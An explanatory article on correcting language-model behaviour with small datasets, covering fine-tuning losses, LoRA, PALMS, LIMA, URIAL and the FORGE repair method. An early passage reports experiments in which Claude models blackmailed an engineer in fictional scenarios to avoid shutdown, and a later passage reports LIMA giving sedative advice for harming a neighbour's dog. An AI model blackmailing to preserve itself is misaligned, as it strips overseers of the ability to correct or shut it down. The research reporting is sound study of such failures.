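# Correcting Language Model Behaviour with Small Datasets

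## What correcting a model's behaviour with little data involves

Behaviour correction changes how a trained language model tends to respond, through further training or direct changes to its weights. It differs from teaching the model new facts or skills, and it often has to be done with very little data. Suppose a user reports that a deployed model completes a harmless sentence about women with an insult, and a tester trying to provoke failures finds several more cases. The maintainers end up with a few dozen prompts on which the model goes wrong, while it behaves well on nearly everything else. *FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the usual situation when a defect surfaces after release. It lists three unappealing options: retrain from scratch, fine-tune broadly and risk disturbing behaviour that was fine, or tolerate the defect.

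### Where a behaviour comes from

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) so that it predicts each next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast body of text. *Jais 2* (Jais Team, 2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes using more than 600 billion tokens of Arabic and 1.6 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. A pretrained model will continue a threat as fluently as a recipe. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using example answers, comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and makes the high-scoring kinds more likely.

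A defect can come from either pretraining or post-training. In experiments with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* considers two explanations. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded such conduct, or the conduct might have come from the pretrained model and post-training had failed to discourage it. Anthropic now thinks the second explanation is largely correct. Almost all of its alignment training at the time consisted of ordinary chat, whereas the scenarios had the model acting on its own with software tools. The longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), proposes that when safety training covers a situation poorly, the model reverts to what its pretraining text would suggest an AI does in such a story. One piece of evidence is that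 misconduct became significantly more common when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude.

The maintainers' forty prompts may be the whole defect or a small sample of a much wider one, and forty prompts alone are rarely enough to tell which. Kutasov and colleagues think it sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as weakness to one jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards). They thought it a poor idea for blackmail, which they saw as a symptom of a broader failure that narrow training would probably leave in place.

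A model's behaviour, which is what it tends to produce in ordinary use, is also distinct from its capability, which is what it can produce under favourable conditions. A model that can find the error in a proof but tells the student who wrote it that the proof is fine has a defect of behaviour. The two can change fairly independently. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on a small set of hand-written answers and compared it with the original on 18 capability measures, including arithmetic and word analogies. Twelve results stayed within 1% of the original and the rest within 3%, although the tone and content of answers on sensitive topics had changed markedly. Changing one can still affect the other, because both depend on the same weights.

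### The training methods

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of a given response to a given prompt. For one example it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the wanted response, $T$ is the number of tokens in that response, $y_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the response tokens before that position. The model's weights are $\theta$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns with those weights. If the model gives the next wanted token a probability of 0.1, that token adds about 2.30 to the sum (using natural logarithms). Raising the probability to 0.5 cuts this to about 0.69. Training computes how each weight affects the loss, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats with the next batch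 of examples. Training on a small dataset involves few repetitions. Solaiman and Dennison went through their 80 texts twice in batches of four, so they updated their model of 175 billion weights 40 times.

The maintainers have bad outputs, but SFT needs good ones, so somebody must decide what the model should have written in each case and write it. Alternatively, they can train on the bad outputs alone by lowering their probability, which is called unlikelihood training. However, this doesn't specify which outputs should become more likely instead. When Hsu and colleagues used unlikelihood training as a baseline, they added an ordinary language-modelling loss on harmless prompts to keep the model's other behaviour from changing.

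Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both kinds of response. Each training item is a preference pair: a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$ (the subscripts abbreviate "win" and "lose"). The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

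$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to the whole response $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the model after SFT. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that controls how far the model moves from the reference.

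At the start the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, the quantity inside $\sigma$ rises to about 0.139 with $\beta = 0.1$, which the Jais Team chose after a search. The loss falls only to about 0.626, so training still pushes strongly in the same direction. Earlier approaches to learning from preferences first trained a separate reward model to score responses, then ran reinforcement learning against it. DPO skips both steps, which is much of its appeal to people with limited hardware.

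The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the bad one drops faster. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem, known as likelihood displacement, and connects it with pairs whose two responses are nearly equal in quality. SFT on the preferred response avoids it, since the SFT loss falls only when that response becomes more likely.

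Both losses tell the training procedure what to aim for. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) concerns a separate matter, namely which numbers the procedure may change. Much of a language model consists of large matrices of weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every entry of such a matrix $W$. LoRA freezes $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16,777,216 weights. With rank 8, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 weights, one for every 256 in $W$. Common training algorithms store several extra numbers for each weight they change, so training only $A$ and $B$ saves a lot of memory. The frozen matrix must still be kept in memory and used in every calculation. The low rank also limits the correction, which can shift the matrix's output in at most eight independent directions.

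LoRA does little to help when examples are scarce. Hsu and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters with an unlikelihood loss on a few dozen prompts, and measured gender bias fell on four of the five models and rose slightly on the fifth.

### Three kinds of scarcity

As that result shows, "low-resource" can refer to a shortage of labelled examples, computing power or expert time. A project may have plenty of one and still lack the others.

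Hsu and colleagues had few labels but ample computing power. They used a pool of 42 training prompts and an A100, a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A student with one consumer graphics card can easily be in the opposite position. The student can download UltraFeedback, a collection that Pang and colleagues used, which has about 61,000 preference pairs with scores from language models. That is more labels than the card can comfortably process, though probably none of them concern the defect the student wants to correct.

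Solaiman and Dennison were limited by expert time rather than computing power. They did the work at OpenAI, which funded it, and they could fine-tune the largest GPT-3. But they first had to settle a position on each of eight sensitive topics, then write prompts, answer outlines and style guidelines, and hire a professional writer for the answers. They describe writing prompts as extremely resource-intensive. A second dataset for another culture would have required repeating all the human work, but hardly any more hardware.

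A shortage of expert time and a shortage of labels are separate problems, even though experts produce labels. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios, so they had enough examples, but sound judgement about which responses were worth imitating was scarcer. At one point they selected transcripts using the preference model (which scores responses) from their ordinary post-training. This worked worse than selecting with a language model they had instructed to check for misconduct. They attribute the result to the preference model being poorly calibrated about proper conduct in such situations.

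LoRA reduces the computing power that training needs. Synthetic data, meaning examples that a model writes, helps when labels are scarce, but generating it takes computing power, and someone still has to say what a good response looks like. An automatic detector can also replace labels. The repair method in *FORGE* relies on one that scores text for toxicity. I expect this to work poorly for flattery, which has no equally simple score.

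The term also has an established use for languages with little training text. *Jais 2* addresses a related problem, the underrepresentation of Arabic in global training data. This shortage occurs at the pretraining stage and is separate from a shortage of corrections.

### How small is small

Published datasets for changing model behaviour vary widely in size. *Safety at One Shot*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR conference, reports that a single example restored safe behaviour in models that had lost it through fine-tuning. LIMA, a 2023 study of instruction-following, used 1,000 selected responses. Kutasov and colleagues used millions of tokens, first with scenarios that tempted the AI to misbehave and then with their "difficult advice" set, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice.

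| Dataset | Examples | Volume of text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety at One Shot* | 1 | — | Restore lost safety behaviour |
| Hsu and colleagues | 42 prompts, of which 36–40 used per model | — | Reduce gender bias and toxicity |
| Solaiman and Dennison | 80 texts | 40–340 words each | Change answers on sensitive topics |
| LIMA | 1,000 responses | — | Teach the manner of an assistant |
| Kutasov and colleagues, difficult advice | — | 3 million tokens | Reduce blackmail and similar conduct |
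| Kutasov and colleagues, first temptation set | about 10,000 transcripts | 30 million tokens | Same |
| Kutasov and colleagues, larger temptation set | — | 85 million tokens | Same |
| *Jais 2* | over 200,000 preference pairs | — | General preference training |

Solaiman and Dennison call their dataset small, and Kutasov and colleagues use the same word for difficult advice, though it is far larger. Even if all 80 of Solaiman and Dennison's texts had run to the full 340 words, they would total 27,200 words, or roughly 36,000 tokens at the usual rate for English. Difficult advice has three million tokens, more than eighty times as many, and the true ratio is probably a hundred or more, since many of the 80 texts must have been shorter. A claim that "small datasets suffice" therefore means little unless the dataset's size is given. Difficult advice can still fairly be called small in its own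 setting, because Anthropic reports that it matched the improvement from a set 28 times larger.

The number of examples can mislead in other ways too. The transcripts in the first temptation set average about 3,000 tokens, several times the length of any PALMS answer. Of the 42 prompts that Hsu and colleagues assembled, only nine needed repair on GPT-2, because the model's output on the others was already below their toxicity threshold. And the single example in the first row revived a behaviour that the model once had, which is probably easier than instilling a new one, as the 80 texts in the third row did.

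### Four views on the best course

People who work on these problems have arrived at four broad answers.

- Write a small set by hand, because a pretrained model already has a wide repertoire and a few dozen to a thousand careful examples are enough to steer it.
- Edit the model directly, because a handful of examples is too little for ordinary fine-tuning to find a stable direction, whereas one can compute a targeted change to selected weights from each defect.
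- Let models expand a few human judgements into training data, because people can state principles far faster than they can write the thousands of examples that put those principles to work.
- Train on broad data at scale, because a deployed model meets situations that no small set anticipates.

Limited resources rule out some of these options. Maintainers with forty prompts and one machine cannot take the fourth option, while a large laboratory can take any of them and combine several. Where there is a real choice, it depends on whether a small correction survives later training and reaches situations unlike its examples, whether carefully selected examples work better than random ones, and how much the correction damages the model's other abilities.

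## The case for a small hand-written dataset

Pretraining text includes patient and cruel answers, sound and bogus medical advice, and people who either correct a friend's mistake or go along with it. A model that has learned to predict all of this can produce any of it. If so, correcting the model requires little new learning, mainly a change in which of these behaviours it uses when someone asks a question. A few dozen examples can do that if they are consistent, because the model picks up whatever they have in common. One can test this view by checking whether the change extends to subjects not covered by the examples, and whether larger models, which have learned more from pretraining, respond more strongly to the same examples.

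### PALMS: eighty texts and eight sizes of GPT-3

The first substantial evidence came in 2021 from PALMS, the process that Solaiman and Dennison applied to GPT-3. According to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), PALMS grew out of work for a customer who wanted respectful output.

Solaiman and Dennison began by writing a position on each of eight sensitive topics. For example, they wrote that the model should not diagnose illness or prescribe treatment, and that it should treat beauty and likeability as subjective. On politics, it should stay nonpartisan except where someone is undermining human rights or the law.

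Most of the prompts they wrote had nothing to do with these positions. Seventy were general questions on history, science, technology and government policy, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. They chose that number after a pilot on the largest model, in which punctuation, answer length and success at answering the question mostly levelled off at around 60 samples. Only ten prompts addressed categories where the model had initially done badly, such as "What makes a person beautiful?"

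For each of those ten, the researchers drafted an outline of an acceptable answer. The outline for "Why does my boss yell?" lists a loud environment, frustration and joy as possible reasons, and includes the point that the right reaction depends on the relationship. A professional writer turned the outlines into prose. The style guide ruled out the first person, anecdotes and contractions, and called for a simplified answer in the opening sentence. One of the researchers had written an earlier batch herself. The model trained on that batch reproduced its weaker writing and tended to give more biased answers.

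After fine-tuning eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, the researchers tested each with five questions per category, all chosen to expose weaknesses. Three answers to each question gave 120 answers per model. Three people rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model had produced it. These are the average ratings for the largest model:

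| Category | Original GPT-3 | After PALMS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | 1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Political opinion and destabilisation | 2.38 | 3.58 | 1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | 1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
| Abuse, violence and threat | 2.86 | 3.93 | 1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
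| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | 0.21 |

The mean rating over the eight categories rises from 2.88 to 3.92. The gains are uneven, and with 15 answers per category, the two smallest are weak evidence of improvement. An answer in a category with a respectable average can still contain a bad sentence. One test question came from a child describing sexual abuse by a teacher. The original model produced a story about spiritual teachers. The tuned model called the conduct grooming and told the child to be "very grateful" for having a choice, then suggested telling the police or another adult. The researchers had picked that answer because its rating was close to the category's average.

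The second metric was toxicity, which Solaiman and Dennison measured with the Perspective API, an automatic scorer that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. Averaged over four kinds of toxicity, the tuned models scored lower than the originals at every size. For the third metric, a word count, they had each model complete phrases such as "People would describe the White person as" 800 times and recorded the most common descriptive word for each group. At 175 billion weights, tuning changed the top word for White people from "Supremacist" to "Canadians". For men it changed from "Hero" to "Computer", which is neither clearly better nor clearly worse. Some of the smaller tuned models still produced "Isil" or "Terrorism" for Muslims. One top word per group is weak evidence, and Solaiman and Dennison present the exercise as qualitative.

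Good prose alone might have caused the improvement, since seventy of the eighty texts were well-written answers to ordinary questions. To check this, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, matched for length. On toxicity, the control models scored between the original models and those tuned on the PALMS texts, so good writing accounted for some of the improvement. However, the control passages were not answers to questions, whereas the PALMS texts were, and every rated test prompt was a question. Part of the remaining gap may therefore come from learning to answer questions. Solaiman and Dennison suggest a more precise control, a set of equally good answers written from the opposite values, but they did not run it.

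Both predictions held up. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart in the training set. Solaiman and Dennison speculate that the model was drawing on similar text from pretraining. The effect also grew with model size. The largest of the eight models was the most toxic before tuning and the least toxic after. Solaiman and Dennison suggest that as models grow exponentially, the number of examples needed should fall linearly. Eight sizes of one model family are weak evidence for a general law, though later results also support it.

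The last step is to repeat the process. The researchers used a separate validation set to find where the model still failed, improved the dataset once, and then ran the final test. The finished dataset was about 120 kilobytes, roughly one five-millionth the size of the 570 gigabytes of text used to pretrain GPT-3.

### LIMA and the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a general claim, which they named the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. They proposed that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, by which they mean the training that turns a model into an assistant, teaches it only which kind of format to use with users. If so, a rather small set of examples should be enough for alignment. They tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA, a pretrained Meta model with 65 billion weights,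 on 1,000 prompts and responses, using SFT without preference data or reinforcement learning.

The researchers hand-picked most of the examples and wrote the other 200 themselves. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 400, half of them from science and technology. Another 200 came from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

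LIMA aimed for prompts that were as varied as possible and responses that were as uniform in style as possible. From Stack Exchange, it took the top answer to a highly rated question if that answer scored at least 10. It excluded answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers in the first person, and answers that referred to other answers. The researchers also wrote 200 responses themselves, in which they often acknowledged the question before answering it.

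Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answers equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. The researchers collected the other systems' answers in April 2023. The most informative comparison was with Alpaca, for which Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the same LLaMA model on 52,000 machine-written examples. People preferred LIMA's answers, although it was trained on about a fiftieth as many examples.

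Zhou and colleagues also varied the data on a smaller model with 7 billion weights, and had ChatGPT grade its answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Training on Stack Exchange answers filtered for quality and style raised the grade by half a point compared with unfiltered answers. Varied Stack Exchange questions also worked better than wikiHow questions, which all ask "how to" do something, though the researchers concede that the two sites differ in other ways. Using up to sixteen times as much filtered data made no difference. They mention in passing that the small model trained more stably on at least 2,000 examples, whereas 1,000 sufficed for the large one, which agrees with what PALMS found about model size.

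For someone correcting a behaviour, the most useful result is that adding 30 dialogues to the dataset made LIMA much better at conversation. None of the original 1,000 examples had more than one exchange, and in six of ten test conversations LIMA failed to follow the prompt within three turns. The researchers then added the dialogues, which enlarged the dataset by 3%, and retrained from the pretrained model. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The test covered only ten conversations, but the improvement was large.

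LIMA did less well on safety, although 13 of its training examples showed the model declining a harmful or malicious request. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It did worse when the intent was implicit. For example, it gave a user who wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog the name of a sedative and advice on giving it. Thirteen examples were evidently enough to teach the model to refuse obvious harmful requests, but not to recognise harm in roundabout ones. The researchers say that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product, and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak answer.

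### The limiting case: no training at all

If the behaviour is already in the model, it might be possible to bring it out without changing any weights. Solaiman and Dennison wondered whether putting their examples in the prompt would work as well as fine-tuning, but GPT-3's context window was too small for all 80. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tried prompting with far fewer. Their method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011-token text before every user query. The text gives general instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, followed by three sample questions with carefully styled answers.

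OpenAI models graded answers to 1,000 test instructions on a scale from 1 to 5. The pretrained Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with the URIAL prefix, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's own fine-tuned version. Llama 2 with 70 billion weights also scored slightly higher with URIAL than after Meta's full post-training (4.74 against 4.67), but the 7-billion-weight version scored slightly lower (4.33 against 4.47).

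The safety scores are more relevant to correction. The small Llama 2 scored 1.57 with a bare question template, 4.29 with three examples and 4.97 with eight, while the post-trained version scored 5.00. The large Llama 2 scored 4.88 with a single example, about renewable energy. That example does not show how to refuse harmful requests, so the instructions were probably the main reason for the high score.

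Lin and colleagues also measured how much post-training changes a model's choice of tokens. They took answers from a tuned model and, at each position, gave its pretrained version the same preceding text. The tuned model's choice was the pretrained model's most probable next token in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The largest changes were in words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and in other parts of disclaimers and refusals.

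They read this as direct support for the hypothesis. The count does suggest that little has changed, but it understates how much a small change can matter. The original model was continuing text that the tuned model had begun, and a reply that opens with "sorry" is already likely to become a refusal. Someone correcting a model that agrees with false claims may only need to change whether a hundred-token answer opens with "Yes" or "No".

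*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) later compared URIAL with official fine-tuned models on MT-Bench, a test of instruction-following over two turns. On the first turn, URIAL was competitive but matched the fine-tuned version only for Mistral-7B and the large Llama 2, the two models that had done best in the original study. On the second turn, it was significantly worse. The paper suggests this is because the prefix contains no example with a second turn. Zhou and colleagues closed the same gap with 30 dialogues.

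It is still worth trying a prompt before writing a dataset. This takes an afternoon and tests whether the model can already produce the desired behaviour, which the small-dataset approach relies on. If no prompt works, a few dozen training examples may well fail too.

### Building a set against agreeing with false claims

Suppose a model tends to agree when a user states something false, and a small team wants to correct this with about a hundred examples. The case and its numbers are invented, but the steps follow what worked in PALMS and LIMA.

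The team begins with a written rule, as Solaiman and Dennison did with their positions. "Don't be sycophantic" is too vague to label examples by. If the user's claim is false, a usable rule might require the model to say so within the first two sentences, give the correct fact and the reason for it, and not change its verdict because the user is confident, qualified or upset. The model would also have to confirm true claims without hedging and say when a claim is a matter of taste or open dispute. The rule has to cover true and disputed claims from the start, because the dataset will need examples of both.

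The prompts should vary in everything except the behaviour being taught. A user can assert a falsehood, build it into a question ("Why does water boil at a higher temperature up a mountain?"), support it by claiming twenty years' experience as a chef, or ask for proofreading of an essay that contains it. Often the user pushes back only after the first answer, by saying that the model is wrong. LIMA's trouble with conversation suggests that single exchanges won't teach a model to keep to a correct answer when this happens, so perhaps a quarter of the examples should have two or more turns.

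If every prompt contained a false claim, the model could fit the data by always disagreeing with the user, which is a simpler rule than the intended one. The team therefore also needs prompts where agreement is right. One way to get them is to write each fact in two versions. In the first, the user says that water boils at a lower temperature at altitude, so pasta takes longer. In the second, the user says that it boils at a higher temperature, so pasta cooks faster. The target answers are "Yes, because the air pressure is lower" and "It's the other way round, because the air pressure is lower". The two prompts differ only in whether the claim is true, so the model has to base its answer on that. Sixty facts give 120 such prompts, and 30 questions of taste or open dispute bring the total to 150. In some of the two-turn examples, the user should correct a real mistake by the model, and the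 model should concede the point.

Next, two people check draft answers against the rule, working separately. Say they mark 100 drafts as pass or fail. Both pass 60 and both fail 25. The first annotator alone passes 10 more, and the second alone passes 5. They agree on 85 of 100, but two people who pass most drafts will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

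Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.85, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator passed drafts at random at their usual rate. The first annotator passes 70% of drafts and the second 65%, so both would pass a draft with probability 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.455, and both would fail it with probability 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105. Adding these gives $p_e$ = 0.56, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.66. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

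The 15 disputed drafts are more useful than the score. If most of them involve claims that are partly true, the rule doesn't adequately cover such claims, and the team should add a sentence about them and label a fresh batch. If the annotators then both pass 66 drafts and both fail 28, with three disagreements in each direction, agreement is 0.94, chance agreement is about 0.57, and kappa rises to 0.86. For comparison, agreement among human judges in the LIMA study was 78% to 82%, with half a point given when only one judge called a tie and no correction for chance. Those judges were deciding which of two answers was better, which is a looser question than whether an answer follows a written rule.

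The team then removes near-duplicates, because a set of a hundred examples is less varied if ten of them are about the Great Wall. One test compares the three-word sequences in two prompts. "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, isn't it" has ten such sequences, and "The Great Wall of China is visible from space, right" has eight. They share six out of twelve distinct sequences, an overlap of 0.5, so with a cut-off of 0.4 the team would remove one of them. The same filter would delete many of the paired true and false versions, which deliberately differ by only a word or two, so the team has to exempt them. It will also miss prompts that express the same misconception in different words, but the set is small enough for somebody to read all of it and find them.

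Before any training, the team should set test items aside, splitting the data by fact rather than by prompt. Otherwise the true version of the pasta claim could end up in training and the false version in the test, and a good score would be weak evidence that the correction extends to new facts. Fifteen of the sixty facts, in both versions, make a test of 30 prompts. The team might also keep one kind of pressure, such as claimed expertise, out of training altogether, to see whether the correction extends to it. It helps if the people who write the test did not write the training data. Zhou and colleagues used separate groups for the two sets of prompts, though they admit that the groups talked enough to share assumptions. The team also needs a few more prompts for decisions during training, such as when to stop. Zhou and colleagues made that choice by hand, using 50 prompts, because perplexity,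 which measures how badly a model predicts a text, went up as their model's answers improved.

### Style without substance

One obvious worry is that a small dataset may teach a model to sound right without being right. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) gives an example. It compares two versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B, one fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. On unseen problems, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the maths version 46.5%. But when GPT-4o was asked to pick the better answer, using the LIMA study's own instructions for judges, it chose the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the maths version 0.24%.

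This weakens some of LIMA's main evidence, which also comes from people or models choosing the answer they prefer. Those judges may still have been right about parenting advice or holiday plans, where manner is a large part of quality. On multi-step factual questions, the LIMA version was also less accurate (21% against 36%), and the judge mostly preferred the more accurate model. But a preference score can't show whether a correction changed more than the model's tone.

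Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by type as they added training data. Formatting errors mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. They conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that the dispute comes from vague words, and offer a definition. They ask how long a program must be to reach a given score on a task, if it can use the pretrained model for free:

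$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

$T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $P_\theta$ a program with access to those weights. The length counts everything in the program, including any prompt, compressed training examples or small LoRA adapter matrices. The hypothesis is then that this length is small for many hard tasks. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers look for short programs that work, and the length of each one is an upper limit on the minimum.

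Some of these programs are very short. The three pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. A program of around 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little. A few hundred bytes therefore produced most of the improvement, and further gains may require much more information. On this account, Raghavendra and colleagues were right that training can achieve more than a few examples do, but the claim they argued against is stronger than the hypothesis requires.

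One result also gives their side some support. The best score Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get on GSM8K from the pretrained version of SmolLM3, a small open model, was 58.4%, compared with 82.8% after full post-training. The post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which may account for part of the difference.

The PALMS dataset is 120 kilobytes, or slightly less than a million bits before compression, which is well within the range where these programs work. The comparison is only suggestive, because the study of these programs measured maths, translation and instruction-following, not values. It uses "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid confusion with safety research.

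A small dataset can help correct a model's behaviour when the model already has the relevant knowledge. For example, if a model knows how altitude affects boiling but gives in when a chef insists otherwise, the small set against false agreement should help. If the model doesn't know the fact, training it to contradict the chef could teach it to sound sure when it is guessing. The maintainers can tell the two cases apart by first asking each question neutrally, then keeping only the facts the model gets right.

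We also shouldn't expect a dataset written to teach a general manner to correct a behaviour it doesn't address. In *ABC Align*, Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models on 897 examples drawn at random from LIMA and tested them on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to reveal social bias. The models' scores fell by 2.17% and 1.75%, but a general reasoning dataset unrelated to bias raised them by 12.81% and 16.34%. This suggests that BBQ partly measures how carefully a model reads the question, so the small drop after LIMA is weak evidence about the models' values.

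### Whose values a small set encodes

Solaiman and Dennison raised a different objection to their own paper, PALMS. The two of them, working at one American company, wrote the positions a model should take on relationships, beauty, politics and medicine. They based these largely on US and international human rights law, which a footnote describes as the lens they "felt able to model". When asked about the right time to propose, for example, the tuned model talked about both partners' feelings and readiness. They note that treating marriage as a matter of love can impose a Western belief on people who do not share it, yet that category improved by more than a point on their own scale.

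The ratings can't resolve the objection, because the raters used a guide to the authors' positions. A 5 means the answer matches the position, not that the position is good. The raters were also 74% white, and none was over 54. A high kappa has the same limit, since two annotators from the same office may agree almost perfectly about a rule that many users would reject.

Defenders of small datasets can reply that every method encodes somebody's values, and that this one makes them easier to inspect. Anyone can read 80 texts in an evening and object to any of them. Objecting to a preference dataset with hundreds of thousands of comparisons is much harder, because no one person decided which values it encodes. But outsiders need to see the texts to object to them, and OpenAI kept the 70 general examples private under its data policy.

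The other reply is that a small dataset takes little enough work that people can write their own. OpenAI presented PALMS in this spirit, saying that its users must face the choice of values, within the limits of OpenAI's charter. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation tried something similar, aiming for a model that followed its published AI principles, which include accuracy and avoiding bias. Seneque and colleagues liked LIMA's small scale but not its sources, because a public broadcaster would struggle to defend training on Reddit to someone complaining about a biased answer. They also judged that labelling even a small sample would take up too much of the editorial staff's time.

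GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote a question and an answer from each of 897 news articles. It then rewrote every answer twice, once to fit the broadcaster's principles and once to violate them, using two staff-reviewed answers as a guide. Training open models on the resulting preference pairs took about four hours on a single graphics card. On TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, the trained Llama-3-8B scored 23.51% higher than its pretrained version. It also beat Meta's own post-trained version by 5.2%, although Meta had used more than 10 million human-annotated examples. Meta's version did significantly better on BBQ, a test of social bias. Seneque and colleagues think that detecting such bias needs a wider range of examples than they had.

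The project shows that an institution can put its own principles into a model at modest cost. It is less clear how much of the result is the institution's own, because an American company's model generated every training example and the bias test uses categories from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, as Seneque and colleagues acknowledge.

A method that takes so little work is also easier to misuse. Solaiman and Dennison think that, because GPT-3's pretraining text is so broad, their process could in theory make a model support nearly any position, including hateful ones. They also warn that when someone decides what a large group believes, minorities within it tend to lose their say. A dataset written by a community's leaders would have this problem too. The method may work worst for the people with most reason to want it. It relies on behaviour learned in pretraining, so Solaiman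 and Dennison expect that it may work less well for cultures that the pretraining text barely covers. They tested only US English, so their results don't show how much less well.

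## The case for editing the model directly when examples are few

PALMS and LIMA both relied on good answers, which maintainers with forty insulting completions don't have and may not have time to write. Advocates of direct editing think ordinary fine-tuning suits this situation badly. Fine-tuning averages the changes computed from individual examples and relies on the average being right in general. The quirks of individual examples mostly cancel out across thousands of examples but not across forty, because the random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. Forty examples therefore leave ten times as much random error as 4,000. There are also countless ways to adjust a model's billions of weights to make forty outputs less likely, and many of them would disturb unrelated outputs.

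A local edit can be computed from a single bad output, without averaging over many examples. The method finds the point where the output went wrong and computes a small change to the weights that makes the model more likely to produce something else there. A second bad output requires a second calculation, but the first remains valid. Hsu and colleagues make this argument for FORGE, their method for repairing biased and toxic text.

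### How FORGE repairs a sentence

FORGE handles one prompt at a time. Suppose the model continues the prompt "People said the woman was" with "loud and awful to her friends". The sentence is invented, but Hsu and colleagues used the settings below.

1. The model writes its continuation by always choosing the most probable next token. A toxicity classifier scores the growing text from 0 to 1 after each token, and FORGE notes where the score first passes 0.1.
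2. The token at that point may not be the culprit, since a phrase can become toxic only when its last word arrives. FORGE deletes each of the last five tokens in turn and scores the text again. It picks the token whose removal lowers the score most, here "awful".
3. FORGE takes the 30 tokens that the model ranks highest at that position and tries each in place of the culprit. Those that leave the text toxic, such as "horrible", go into a suppressed set, and the others into an acceptable set. The highest-ranked acceptable token, say "kind", becomes the target.
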